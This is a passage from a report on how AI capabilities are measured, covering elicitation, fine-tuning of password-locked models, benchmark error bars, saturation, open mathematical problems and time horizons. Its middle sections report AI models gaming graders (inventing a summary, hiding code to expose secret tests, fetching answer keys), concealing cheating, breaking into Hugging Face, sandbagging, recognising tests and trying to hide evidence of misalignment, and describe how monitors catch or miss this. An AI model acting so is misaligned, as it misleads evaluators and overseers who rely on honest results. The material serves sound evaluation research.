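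McFadyen and colleagues measured how much models gain from outside help in recognizing correct answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, allowing models to submit more answers added 9.3 points without feedback on whether each answer was right, and 25.2 points with it. Even the smaller figure assumes that someone can pick out the correct submission. A scientist working on an unanswered question would have neither form of help, although a second model can sometimes provide it. In one case surveyed by Davidson and colleagues, a model trained to rate solutions chose the best of 100, which was worth a factor of more than 26 on a mathematics benchmark but made each answer about 200 times as expensive.

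With a fixed budget, making more attempts means making each one shorter. When McFadyen and colleagues split each budget into ten short runs, the average score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, the average rose by less than three points and the three newest models scored lower, presumably because a tenth of the budget was often too little to finish a hard problem.

### Fine-tuning

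Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, can make a model show by default an ability that a tester might otherwise find only with a lucky prompt. But testers seldom know everything an ordinary model can do, so they can't tell whether fine-tuning has brought out all of its abilities. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by building models whose hidden ability they knew. They trained one coding model to write good programs when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate the poor programs of a much weaker model when it did not. They then tried to get the good programs without the password.

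For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each answer contains so little information. Demonstrations on one kind of problem also recovered performance on other kinds. When the researchers had no good demonstrations but could recognise good answers, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's better attempts, still recovered most of the ability as long as the early attempts weren't too poor. Training on demonstrations that were often wrong left performance lower, however many the researchers used.

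Later work supports the main result but narrows it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) built models that deliberately underperformed on certain tests. Training a model on one correct demonstration from such a test restored its full performance. Better prompts did not reliably do this, and neither did training on demonstrations from tests where the models were already doing their best, so training on one task doesn't always restore performance on another.

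Researchers have also tried to restore hidden abilities without retraining by using activation steering, which alters a model's internal signals as it runs. An earlier comparison found that steering failed where fine-tuning worked, but *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports a version that matched fine-tuning on eleven password-locked models. That version recovered nothing from models whose makers had instead hidden the ability with circuit-breaking, which redirects the internal signals every time the model runs.

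Fine-tuning can also teach a model new skills, which makes a rise in its score harder to interpret. Taylor and colleagues found that their training sometimes improved models that had not been underperforming. The amount of training helps show whether a skill is new. One example can't teach a model to program, so a large jump after one example must come mostly from skill the model already had, or from something simple like learning the expected format. After thousands of examples, the model may have learned the task from the fine-tuning. The difference may not matter to someone worried about misuse, because anyone who can fine-tune the model could get the same result.

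### Whether strong elicitation gives an upper bound

A developer deciding whether to release a model wants to know the most it could do. One common argument is that if a skilled team tries every available technique and still can't get the model to do a task, others won't be able to either. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, sets out the assumptions this argument needs.

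When the concern is that people will misuse a model, the testers must be more capable than those people. A team of 100 full-time contractors is probably as capable as the lone terrorists it represents. But the test results hold only while conditions stay the same. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can repeat the tests when better techniques appear. Once anyone can download the model, the original team would have to match everything other researchers later discover.

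The argument is harder to make when the model might do better in use than in the test. In the test, it might avoid harmful tasks, imitate how an ordinary person would respond, or hold back on purpose. Fine-tuning can correct this only if the model underperforms in the same way on the training examples. Redwood Research imagines a developer with ten dangerous tasks who trains on five and tests on the other five. If the model underperforms on just one task, and that task is in the test half, the training won't correct it.

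Training also has to reward the model's best work, which is difficult if that work is better than people can demonstrate or judge. The best approach for a model may differ from a person's. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants did, so training them to copy people could make them worse. Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations, but it can only reward strategies the model tries.

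Password-locked models let developers check some of this in advance, and the results with few demonstrations are encouraging. But these results are indirect evidence, because people built the underperformance into those models and knew how much ability there was to recover. A model with skills that nobody has managed to bring out can't be tested this way.

An upper bound can also fail for ordinary reasons. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, but almost three times as much with two settings that OpenAI already offered its customers. Developers also replace their models within months, so few people spend long learning how to get the best from any one model. An upper bound is therefore more credible if it specifies the users, budget and period it covers and leaves a margin for better techniques. Davidson and colleagues propose such a margin, called a safety buffer, under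 which developers would apply protections before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous. By their estimates, the buffer would have to be large, because a single technique was often worth a fivefold increase in training compute and researchers can combine several.

### How far published studies trail the best models

Most people learn what AI can do from studies by researchers who have less money and time than AISI or the developers. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measured how far the models in such studies fall behind the best ones available. Gringras and Salahshoor found 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education or scientific reasoning. For 12,668 of them, they could use the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare the strongest model tested with the strongest one on the market at the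 time.

The median gap was 10.45 points and was growing by about 4 points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released about nine months apart in 2025, differ by 7.9 points. The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers don't include their test dates, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate them. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Researchers who record the date may also choose their models more carefully, so the figure for the whole literature could lie between the two.

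These gaps reflect only the choice of model. A study that tested the best model available with its reasoning switched off and no tools would have a gap of zero. Of 524 full papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 111 reported whether it was on, so readers often can't tell. About half of all abstracts still drew conclusions about "AI" or language models in general. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun the studies, so their audit doesn't show how many conclusions would change with a better model. But a paper reporting that "AI" fails at a medical task may have shown only that one older model failed with one set of settings.

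### What an evaluator should disclose

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist for papers that test language models. Its most basic requirements are the exact version of the model and the date of the test, since a name like "GPT-4" can refer to several versions released months apart. Readers also need the prompt, the reasoning setting, the tools and a description of the harness, not just its name. For example, the ARC-AGI-3 results would have been very hard to interpret without knowing which parts of its earlier work the model could still see.

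AISI asks evaluators to state every limit on tokens, turns, time and money. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing the full curve of scores against budget and comparing models at the same budgets. Evaluators should also report the number of attempts, how they chose the final answer, and whether the model found out that earlier answers were wrong. If the model was fine-tuned, readers need to know how many examples were used and how closely they resembled the test.

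An evaluator who claims that a model cannot do something should also describe the techniques that failed and how long people spent on them. The evaluator should separate the model's own mistakes from crashes, refusals and exhausted budgets. If scores were still rising when the budget ran out, the evaluator should report the final score as a lower bound.

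## Models that exploit the grader, recognise the test or hold back

A test with sound items and a generous budget can still give a misleading result because of what the model does during the test.

### Exploiting the grader

METR calls it "cheating" when a model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. Other researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes a simple case. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a list of tasks that included summarising an article, but the file for that task was empty. The model read the scoring program, saw that it checked only the format of the answers, and invented a summary of the missing article.

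METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that models show awareness that users don't want such exploits and disavow them when asked, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the behaviour. General instructions don't reliably stop it. Rogero's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an advocacy group, reproduces some of METR's figures. Models reward hacked in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% when the prompt added "Please do not cheat", and 95% when it asked for methods the designer probably intended. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had more success naming the specific thing to avoid or letting the model give up on the task, but neither change stopped the behaviour entirely.

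Whether a shortcut counts as cheating can depend on the rules. Rogero cites a review in which Cursor, a coding software company, examined 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. An auditing model classified 63% of the successful runs as ones where Claude had retrieved a known fix instead of working one out. A programmer at work would use a published fix, but the benchmark is meant to test whether a model can write one. Retrieval during the test, like good guesses and memorized answers, could also explain some passes on tasks that OpenAI's reviewers judged broken.

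Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a high score, so if a flawed grader gives an exploit full marks, training makes the exploit more likely, just as it would a real solution. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of openly available models, each before and after reinforcement learning. In every pair, the trained model exploited the tasks more often, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. Across the pairs, the average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others. The larger increase in coding fits the explanation, since all the models had trained on mathematics and coding problems that software can grade.

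Some of the increase may reflect greater ability, because the untrained models sometimes couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to exploit anything. The researchers designed the settings to make exploits easy, so the rates don't apply to ordinary benchmarks. It isn't clear whether stronger models generally cheat more. In two of the three comparisons that Rogero cites, stronger models cheated more, with one developer's models as an exception in each. In the third, they cheated less.

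### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR could not get a usable estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon because the model cheated (METR, 2026). It did so more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

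METR's usual method, which counts cheating runs as failures, gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours). Discarding those runs gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, the upper end being more than five years of full-time work. Counting them as successes gave over 270 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest figure puts the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, while the highest puts it far above both.

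There is no clearly right way to score runs in which a model exploits the grader, and the choice can change the result substantially. Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, exploits the grader in six runs, solves the task as intended in one and fails in three. Its success rate is 10% if the exploits count as failures, 25% if the evaluator discards them and 70% if they count as successes.

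The 10% is too low if the model would have solved the task in some of those six runs without the loophole. The 70% gives the model credit for programs it never wrote, although finding the loophole may have taken real skill. Discarding the six runs gives 25%, which is too high if the model cheats mainly when it is stuck, because the remaining runs are then the ones that were going well. If all ten runs were exploits, discarding them would leave no data. This happened to METR on several of its long tasks, which are the most informative for a strong model.

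The choice mattered less for earlier models. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR tested in November 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours 45 minutes when cheating runs counted as failures and 3 hours 48 minutes when they counted as successes. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that human review cut the estimate for GPT-5.4 from about 13 hours to about 6. The Decoder notes that only five of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more, so a few runs on long tasks can change a strong model's estimate a great deal. The gap between the two estimates could therefore grow even if models don't cheat much more than they did.

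METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models. That is probably the best available guess, but evaluators can't use the trend to detect a model that has departed from it. Closing the loopholes and repeating the runs would give a better estimate, unless the model found new loopholes. Some loopholes may even lie outside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks, and Rogero reports that they were apparently trying to cheat on their assigned tests.

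### Recognising the test

Researchers measure evaluation awareness by showing a model records of tests and of real use and asking which is which, or by counting how often its written reasoning mentions a test. In 2025, Needham and colleagues used the first method and found that leading models did much better than chance, but not as well as people. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental OpenAI training run. By June 2026, METR was describing substantial reasoning by GPT-5.6 Sol about the test environment.

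A sorting exercise tells the model that some of the records are tests, so it doesn't show whether the model would have wondered about this on its own. Counting mentions misses any recognition that the model doesn't write down, and the count can rise just because the model writes down more of its thinking. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models mentioned opportunities to exploit a task more often after reinforcement learning, but they couldn't tell whether the models thought about these opportunities more or only wrote about them more.

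Evaluation awareness mainly threatens conclusions about how a model tends to behave. If a model recognises a test of honesty and then answers honestly, the result reveals little about its honesty in ordinary use. METR cited evaluation awareness when it said, in a review, that a risk report on Claude Opus 4 might be overconfident about the model's behaviour. But awareness and good behaviour may occur together without one causing the other, because the scenarios that look most artificial may also give a model the least reason to misbehave. Apollo Research found this correlation in GPT-5 but no longer treats it as clear evidence of causation.

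Success on a hard task is much safer evidence, because a model can't write a correct proof just by knowing that it is being tested. But recognising the test can help if the model can find the answers. Rogero describes Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out that it was taking the BrowseComp benchmark and looked for the answer key online. Anthropic documented two runs in which this worked and sixteen in which it failed.

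### Sandbagging

A failure is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability, because a model that recognises a test might fail on purpose. According to *New Frontier AI Trends Report released*, the law firm CMS's summary of AISI's findings, models can sometimes underperform on purpose when a prompt tells them to, but AISI had seen no evidence of them doing it spontaneously.

Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 a reason to sandbag by letting it know that high scores might lead its developers to remove the tested ability or block its release. OpenAI reports that the model still scored 100% on two versions of the test and 99.6% on a third. But in 52% of the samples, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised a test of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend), compared with none of the comparison samples. GPT-5.5 might therefore have answered correctly because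 it realised Apollo was testing for sandbagging. The result is still mildly reassuring, because the model showed its ability despite having a reason to hide it.

Evaluators are not yet good at detecting sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues gave a team of three or four people five models, two of which held back on certain tests. After 160 person-hours, the team had classified only one model correctly. It had missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three normal ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it got two out of five right, which is slightly worse than guessing. Training could raise the scores of normal models too, so a higher score didn't show that a model had been sandbagging.

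AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* reports very little success in detecting deliberate underperformance with methods that rely only on a model's outputs. Examining the model's internal signals was more promising, but harmless quirks such as overusing double negatives caused false alarms. Outside testers often lack the access needed to examine those signals or train the model.

The study can't establish a general detection rate because it had only one team of investigators and ten models, including those in a practice round. A model that worked out when to hold back, without being trained to do so, might reveal this in its written reasoning, or it might adapt and be harder to detect.

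### Reading transcripts and questioning developers

In 2025, METR assessed GPT-5 by reviewing the model's reasoning and sending OpenAI written questions. Its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that an AI reviewer detected many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. A few months later, METR took the same approach with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and published the numbers.

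METR used a monitor based on GPT-5 to check 385 runs for cheating. The monitor flagged 27, and METR's staff read those and confirmed that 14 involved cheating. The monitor had caught 95% of known cases from other models, so it probably missed few exploits of familiar kinds, though it may be worse at spotting new ones. AISI found that every model it checked attempted to cheat, and that models often didn't mention this in their reasoning and didn't reliably admit it when asked. A reviewer therefore has to examine the commands the model ran and the files it changed, as well as its explanations.

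Written reasoning is more important for detecting sandbagging, because a deliberate failure can look exactly like an honest one. METR examined 81 transcripts in which GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's reasoning was visible. A monitor flagged seven for possible sandbagging, but all were false alarms. In an earlier check, the monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples. METR acknowledged that its sample was very limited and that it might not have found direct evidence even if sandbagging had occurred.

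This kind of check works best when the model has to reason at length. In experiments with questions that models could answer only by using a clue, METR found that when a model needed written reasoning to use the clue, that reasoning almost always revealed that it had done so. By the same logic, sabotage of a long project should be easier to detect than a deliberately wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. Developers can spoil this evidence if they penalise a model during training whenever a monitor flags its reasoning, because the model may learn to hide its intentions while continuing to cheat.

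Evaluators can ask the developer about things that transcripts can't show. OpenAI told METR that it had not suppressed relevant abilities in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it knew of no evidence contradicting METR's main results. METR did not verify these statements. Such information can still be useful. During the evaluation, OpenAI warned METR that a bug might have affected the version under test, and METR based its main results on runs made after the warning. But a developer can disclose only what it knows, and it has a commercial interest in a favourable report.

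METR found it partly reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because more dangerous tendencies would probably have been visible too. But OpenAI had also reported cases in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. If a later model cheats less, it may be better behaved or it may have learned to avoid detection. METR says ordinary testing before release can't determine which, because that would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

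## Sampling error and saturation: when a test stops telling models apart

Even when two models take the same sound test under the same conditions, without cheating, the gap between their scores may be too small to show which is better. The items are a sample of those the evaluator could have used, and a different sample would produce slightly different scores. A test also separates models poorly when nearly all of them pass its items or nearly all of them fail.

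### The margin of error on a score

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's items as a random sample from a much larger pool of items that measure the same skill. The evaluator wants the model's average over the whole pool but sees only its average over the sample. If the model gets a share p of n independent items right, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). The range within 1.96 standard errors of the score will contain the pool average about 95% of the time.

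SWE-bench Verified has 500 items. If a model solves 90% of them, its score has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/500) ≈ 0.013 and a margin of about ±2.6 points. The corrected FrontierMath Tier 4 has only 43 items. If a model solves half of them, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/43) ≈ 0.076 and the margin is about ±15 points. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many.

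The formula fails for scores near 0% or 100%. It gives a perfect score a margin of error of zero, but a model that could solve 93.3% of the pool would get all 43 items right about one time in 20 (0.933^43 ≈ 0.05).

The standard error calculation also assumes that the questions are independent. MGSM, a multilingual mathematics benchmark, has 2,500 questions, but these are 250 problems translated into different languages, and a model that solves a problem in French will probably solve it in German. When Miller allowed for this in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, it tripled. Nearly half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from one project, Django, so its margin of error is probably somewhat wider than ±2.6 points too.

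### Comparing two models

If two models are tested on separate samples of items, the standard error of the gap between their scores is √(SE_A² + SE_B²). If they score 90% and 92% on 500 items each, the 2-point gap has a 95% margin of error of about 3.5 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

Usually both models have taken the same items, and an item that both solve or both miss doesn't help distinguish them. Suppose both solve 445 of the 500 items and both miss 35. Of the remaining 20, one model solves 15 and the other solves 5. Their scores are 92% and 90%, and the margin of error calculated from the item-by-item differences is about 1.7 points, so the 2-point gap is probably real. If the models had disagreed on 60 items, split 35 to 25, the margin would have been about 3 points and the same gap would have been inconclusive.

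This paired comparison is more precise because models tend to get the same questions wrong, and Miller calls the gain in precision "free". Readers can't make the comparison from two headline scores, so he asks developers to publish the difference in scores, its standard error and the correlation between the models' results on individual questions.

The same model can also pass an item on one run and fail it on the next. In Miller's analysis, the variance of a score is (Var(x) + E[σ²])/n, where n is the number of items, x is the model's chance of solving an item and σ² is the variance of a single answer to that item. Running each item K times and averaging the results divides E[σ²] by K but leaves Var(x) unchanged. If the model's chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Var(x) is 1/12 and E[σ²] is 1/6. Two runs per item then cut the variance of the score by a third and four cut it by half,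 but more runs can never cut it by more than two-thirds. With 43 items, unlimited runs would shrink the margin of error from ±15 points to about ±9.

The remaining ±9 points come from the choice of problems. They matter when comparing the models' mathematical ability in general, but not when comparing only their performance on those 43 problems.

Evaluators can remove run-to-run variation by setting a model to always give its most likely answer, but Miller advises against it. On a true-or-false question, a 60% chance of being right would become 100%, and a 40% chance would become 0%. In his example, this change triples the variation between items, which repeated runs can't reduce.

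### Why very easy and very hard items add little

Educational testers often describe a test item with a logistic curve. A test-taker of ability θ solves an item of difficulty b with probability P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where a is how sharply the item separates weaker test-takers from stronger ones. P rises with ability at a rate of aP(1 − P), and the variance of a single answer is P(1 − P). The item's information is the square of that rate divided by the variance, or a²P(1 − P).

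If P is the probability that a model solves an item, P(1 − P) is 0.25 for an item it solves half the time and 0.0196 for one it solves 98% of the time, so the easier item carries about one-thirteenth as much information. An evaluator therefore gets about as much information from 43 items that a model solves 98% of the time as from three or four that it solves half the time.

A test near its ceiling separates models poorly, even though a score of 98% has a smaller standard error than a score of 50%, because the score hardly moves when a model improves. An improvement that raises a model's chance of answering a medium-difficulty item correctly from 50% to 62% raises its chance on an easy item from 98% to 98.8%. Over 43 items, that adds about five correct answers if the items are of medium difficulty, but only about a third of an answer if they are easy.

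An item that a model solves 2% of the time is as uninformative as one it solves 98% of the time, so a benchmark that every model fails ranks them no better than one that every model passes. Real benchmarks mix easy and hard items, and an average score of 98% may come from many items the model always solves and one or two it usually misses. The ranking then depends on those few items, which are also the most likely to be faulty.

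### How often benchmarks saturate

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score achievable in practice. If the scores are indistinguishable but not close to that maximum, it calls the benchmark stagnated, because a new kind of model may still score higher. The maximum can be well below 100% when some items are faulty, as on SWE-bench Verified.

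The study covered 60 text benchmarks, mostly ones that developers often used in their own reports or that other researchers cited widely. For each benchmark, Akhtar and colleagues divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error to get R. They then calculated a saturation index, e^(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its standard error. Twenty-nine benchmarks had high saturation, defined as an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those reached 0.9.

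These counts depend heavily on one setting. The index uses √n in place of the number of items, n, so that a few enormous benchmarks don't distort the results. A 500-item benchmark whose top five models score between 88% and 90% has an index of 0.96 with √n but 0.36 with n. When the researchers tried other settings, fewer than a quarter of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five categories, although the order of the benchmarks changed little. The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so a benchmark whose top five models are all stuck at 20% would count as highly saturated. "Nearly half" is therefore a rough figure, and it includes some benchmarks where scores have only stagnated.

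Several common precautions against saturation made no clear difference. Benchmarks that asked for open-ended answers saturated about as often as those with a fixed set of answers, and those with varied wording did no better than those built from templates. Multilingual benchmarks seemed to last longer than English ones, but they were 16 months younger on average. Private benchmarks did no better than public ones, though only four of the benchmarks studied were private, so the study could have missed a large difference.

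Age and size had the most consistent links with saturation. About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, a difference too small to rule out chance. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, but this is partly built into the index, because more items reduce the standard error, which lowers the index for the same gap. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, but the two groups differed so much in age that the researchers treat this result as only suggestive.

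Saturation can also be good news. If a benchmark is valid and models have mastered the task, there is nothing left to measure.

### How long recent benchmarks have lasted

Some benchmarks that were almost impossible for AI systems when they appeared lasted little more than a year.

| Benchmark | Early score | Later score | Room left at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) | None |
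| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) | Some |
| SWE-bench Verified | 33.2% (August 2024) | 80.9% (early 2026) | Little, because of faulty items |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Near zero (2025) | 61%, average of six models (2026) | Some, but wrong answer keys reduce it |

QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported the FrontierMath figures in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra solved 42 of the 43 problems and later solved the remaining one, which no AI had solved before. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The rise from 5% somewhat overstates the improvement because the early score came from the original 50 problems, many of which were faulty. The early ARC-AGI-3 figure comes from ARC Prize's paper on the benchmark. Astra has already saturated that benchmark on ARC Prize's Provider Adapter harness.

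The 61% for Humanity's Last Exam is McFadyen and colleagues' average over ten short runs, so the best single model may score well above it.

### Why replacements cost more

When models pass a test, evaluators need harder problems, which fewer people can write and check. A competent adult can do this for grade-school problems, but FrontierMath required specialists, and its problems still had many errors.

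The labor needed for human baselines grows even faster. If three skilled people do each of 50 tasks, one-hour tasks take 150 hours of work in total. Tasks that take a working month, about 160 hours, need 24,000 hours, or roughly 12 working years, even if nobody gives up. This is probably one reason METR has so few tasks of 16 hours or more.

Running the models also costs more. Epoch AI's newest mathematics benchmark allows $300 per problem, so testing one model on its 68 problems costs about $20,000. A 500-item test with the same allowance could cost $150,000 per model. Evaluators who can't afford that use fewer items, and cutting a test from 500 items to 50 roughly triples its margin of error.

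### Unsolved problems as test items

Using unsolved problems avoids part of this expense, since mathematicians have already written them and no one has to supply an answer. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) adds that solving them is also valuable in itself, because it extends what people know. But graders then have no answer key. Two earlier benchmarks, HorizonMath and Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems, deal with this by choosing problems whose solution is an object that is hard to find but easy to check, such as a graph with certain properties. Most open problems require a general proof instead. Some of the objects may also not exist. Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of its open problems have no solution of the required kind, so any model would fail them, however capable it is.

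FrontierMath Erdős requires models to prove or disprove 68 open conjectures in Lean, a programming language for proofs in which software checks every step. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose the conjectures from the 652 problems still open there in August 2026. He looked for problems that seemed difficult and whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model gets one attempt, $300 and 72 hours for each conjecture. It has no internet access but can search a collection of mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

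In the first run, GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, and the other four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5) solved none. On those scores alone, the difference could be chance, since a model with a 4% success rate would fail all 68 about one time in 16. But in extra attempts, Astra solved one of the two problems in all six tries and the other in all four, so its successes were not luck. Astra is probably the strongest of the five on those two problems, but two problems are weak evidence for a ranking.

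The score also depends on the budget. The testers initially calculated Astra's spending using an older model's prices, which were about half the real ones, so its failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572 each. With the extra money, Astra disproved a third conjecture for $405, but the researchers left that result out of the score. The conjecture dates from 1931 and concerns how tightly whole numbers can be packed if every subset must have a different sum.

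Across all the attempts, which cost over $220,000, Astra solved five of the conjectures. It completed two to five attempts at each of another 56 and solved none of them. Only three conjectures had mixed results, so nearly all were either always or never solved, and such conjectures provide the least information about Astra's ability. The conjectures also aren't fully independent. Seven concern Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers whose pairwise sums are all different, and one insight might solve several of them.

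A model that fails may still have found the mathematical idea, but run out of money while translating its argument into Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an earlier AI solution to an Erdős problem about distances between points. The written proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it needed a deep result that nobody had yet put into Lean.

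By 29 October 2026, people or AI systems had already solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. None of the models Epoch AI had tested by then had training data recent enough to include any of these solutions. Later models might, so Epoch AI can drop the solved problems and compare all models on the rest. That avoids contamination but also removes the problems that have proved easiest, so the next models may again score near zero.

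### The proofs of autumn 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which it said solved 372 problems or groups of problems. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that the company had posed about 4,000. The resulting success rate of about 9% can't serve as a benchmark score because OpenAI has not published the failures, so outsiders can't judge how hard the full set was or try another model on it. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, who wants the company to release the failures.

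The solutions are at different stages of checking. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026) and revised 14 others (Mint, *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*). The three withdrawn papers had no Lean proofs (thezvi, *New Math from OpenAI*, 2026). By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Sutherland expects most of the work to prove correct or repairable, but also expects some serious errors among the results without Lean proofs.

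A Lean proof greatly reduces the risk of a wrong step, but someone still has to confirm that the statement it proves matches the original problem. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code did not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, so the mismatch probably doesn't invalidate the solution.

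OpenAI also announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe subatomic particles, is mathematically sound. On 10 November, five outside physicists the company had convened confirmed that the Lean statement matched that part of the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the 1,147-page written proof was still unpublished and that the other half of the problem, the "mass gap", remains open.

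The status of the most famous claim is less clear. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* states that specialists in computer-checked mathematics have certified the proof. But Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* (2026), published on 25 November, reports that nobody outside the team had yet said that the Lean statement matches the real problem. Both can be true if the specialists checked only that the code runs. James Maynard of Oxford was 98% or 99% confident in the proof. The same report applies the caution about the Lean statement to a second Navier–Stokes proof, which Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted that day.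 That proof also depends on a numerical certificate they had not released.

Even one confirmed proof of this kind would show that AI can help solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, but it would be much weaker evidence of how often a model succeeds or how much of the work it did itself. In the work on the Riemann hypothesis, for example, Alpöge chose the approach and Claude supplied key steps. An unsolved problem can also be contaminated, because unpublished work may contain part of the answer. Infobae reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas in its September proof, an accusation OpenAI denied.

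Some mathematicians object to using open problems as tests. After the September proof, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, warned in an open letter that AI companies could close lines of inquiry early without producing new techniques or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues had signed the letter by early October. First Proof largely avoids this objection because its contributors have already solved the problems they submit. But a score of seven out of ten on it has a margin of error of about ±28 percentage points.

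## Time horizons: ability measured by the length of a task

METR's time horizon measures AI ability in the working time of a skilled person, a unit that means the same thing to most readers and has no built-in maximum. By contrast, a score of seven out of ten on First Proof can't be compared with a percentage on SWE-bench Pro, and neither score can rise once a model solves every problem. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains why task length might measure ability. AI agents often seemed to have the knowledge for each step of a task but to struggle with stringing many steps together, so longer tasks should be harder for them. In METR's data, the time a task took human experts strongly predicted whether a model would succeed.

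### How METR arrives at the number

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the procedure for version 1.1 of METR's test suite. The suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, such as writing a function or training a program to sort data into categories. Each task comes with written instructions and an automatic grader. The tasks fall into 79 families of similar problems, and METR gives each task in a large family less weight, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

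METR then pays software engineers to do the tasks and times their attempts, typically about four per task. It discards the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less affected by one very slow person than an ordinary average is. If two engineers succeed in one hour and four hours, the task's human time is two hours (√(1 × 4)), whereas an ordinary average would give two and a half. METR had no usable measurement for 29% of the tasks, for example because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

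The model attempts each task several times without help, and the grader marks each run as a success or a failure. How long the model takes doesn't matter. METR then fits a curve for the probability p that the model succeeds at a task with human time t:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

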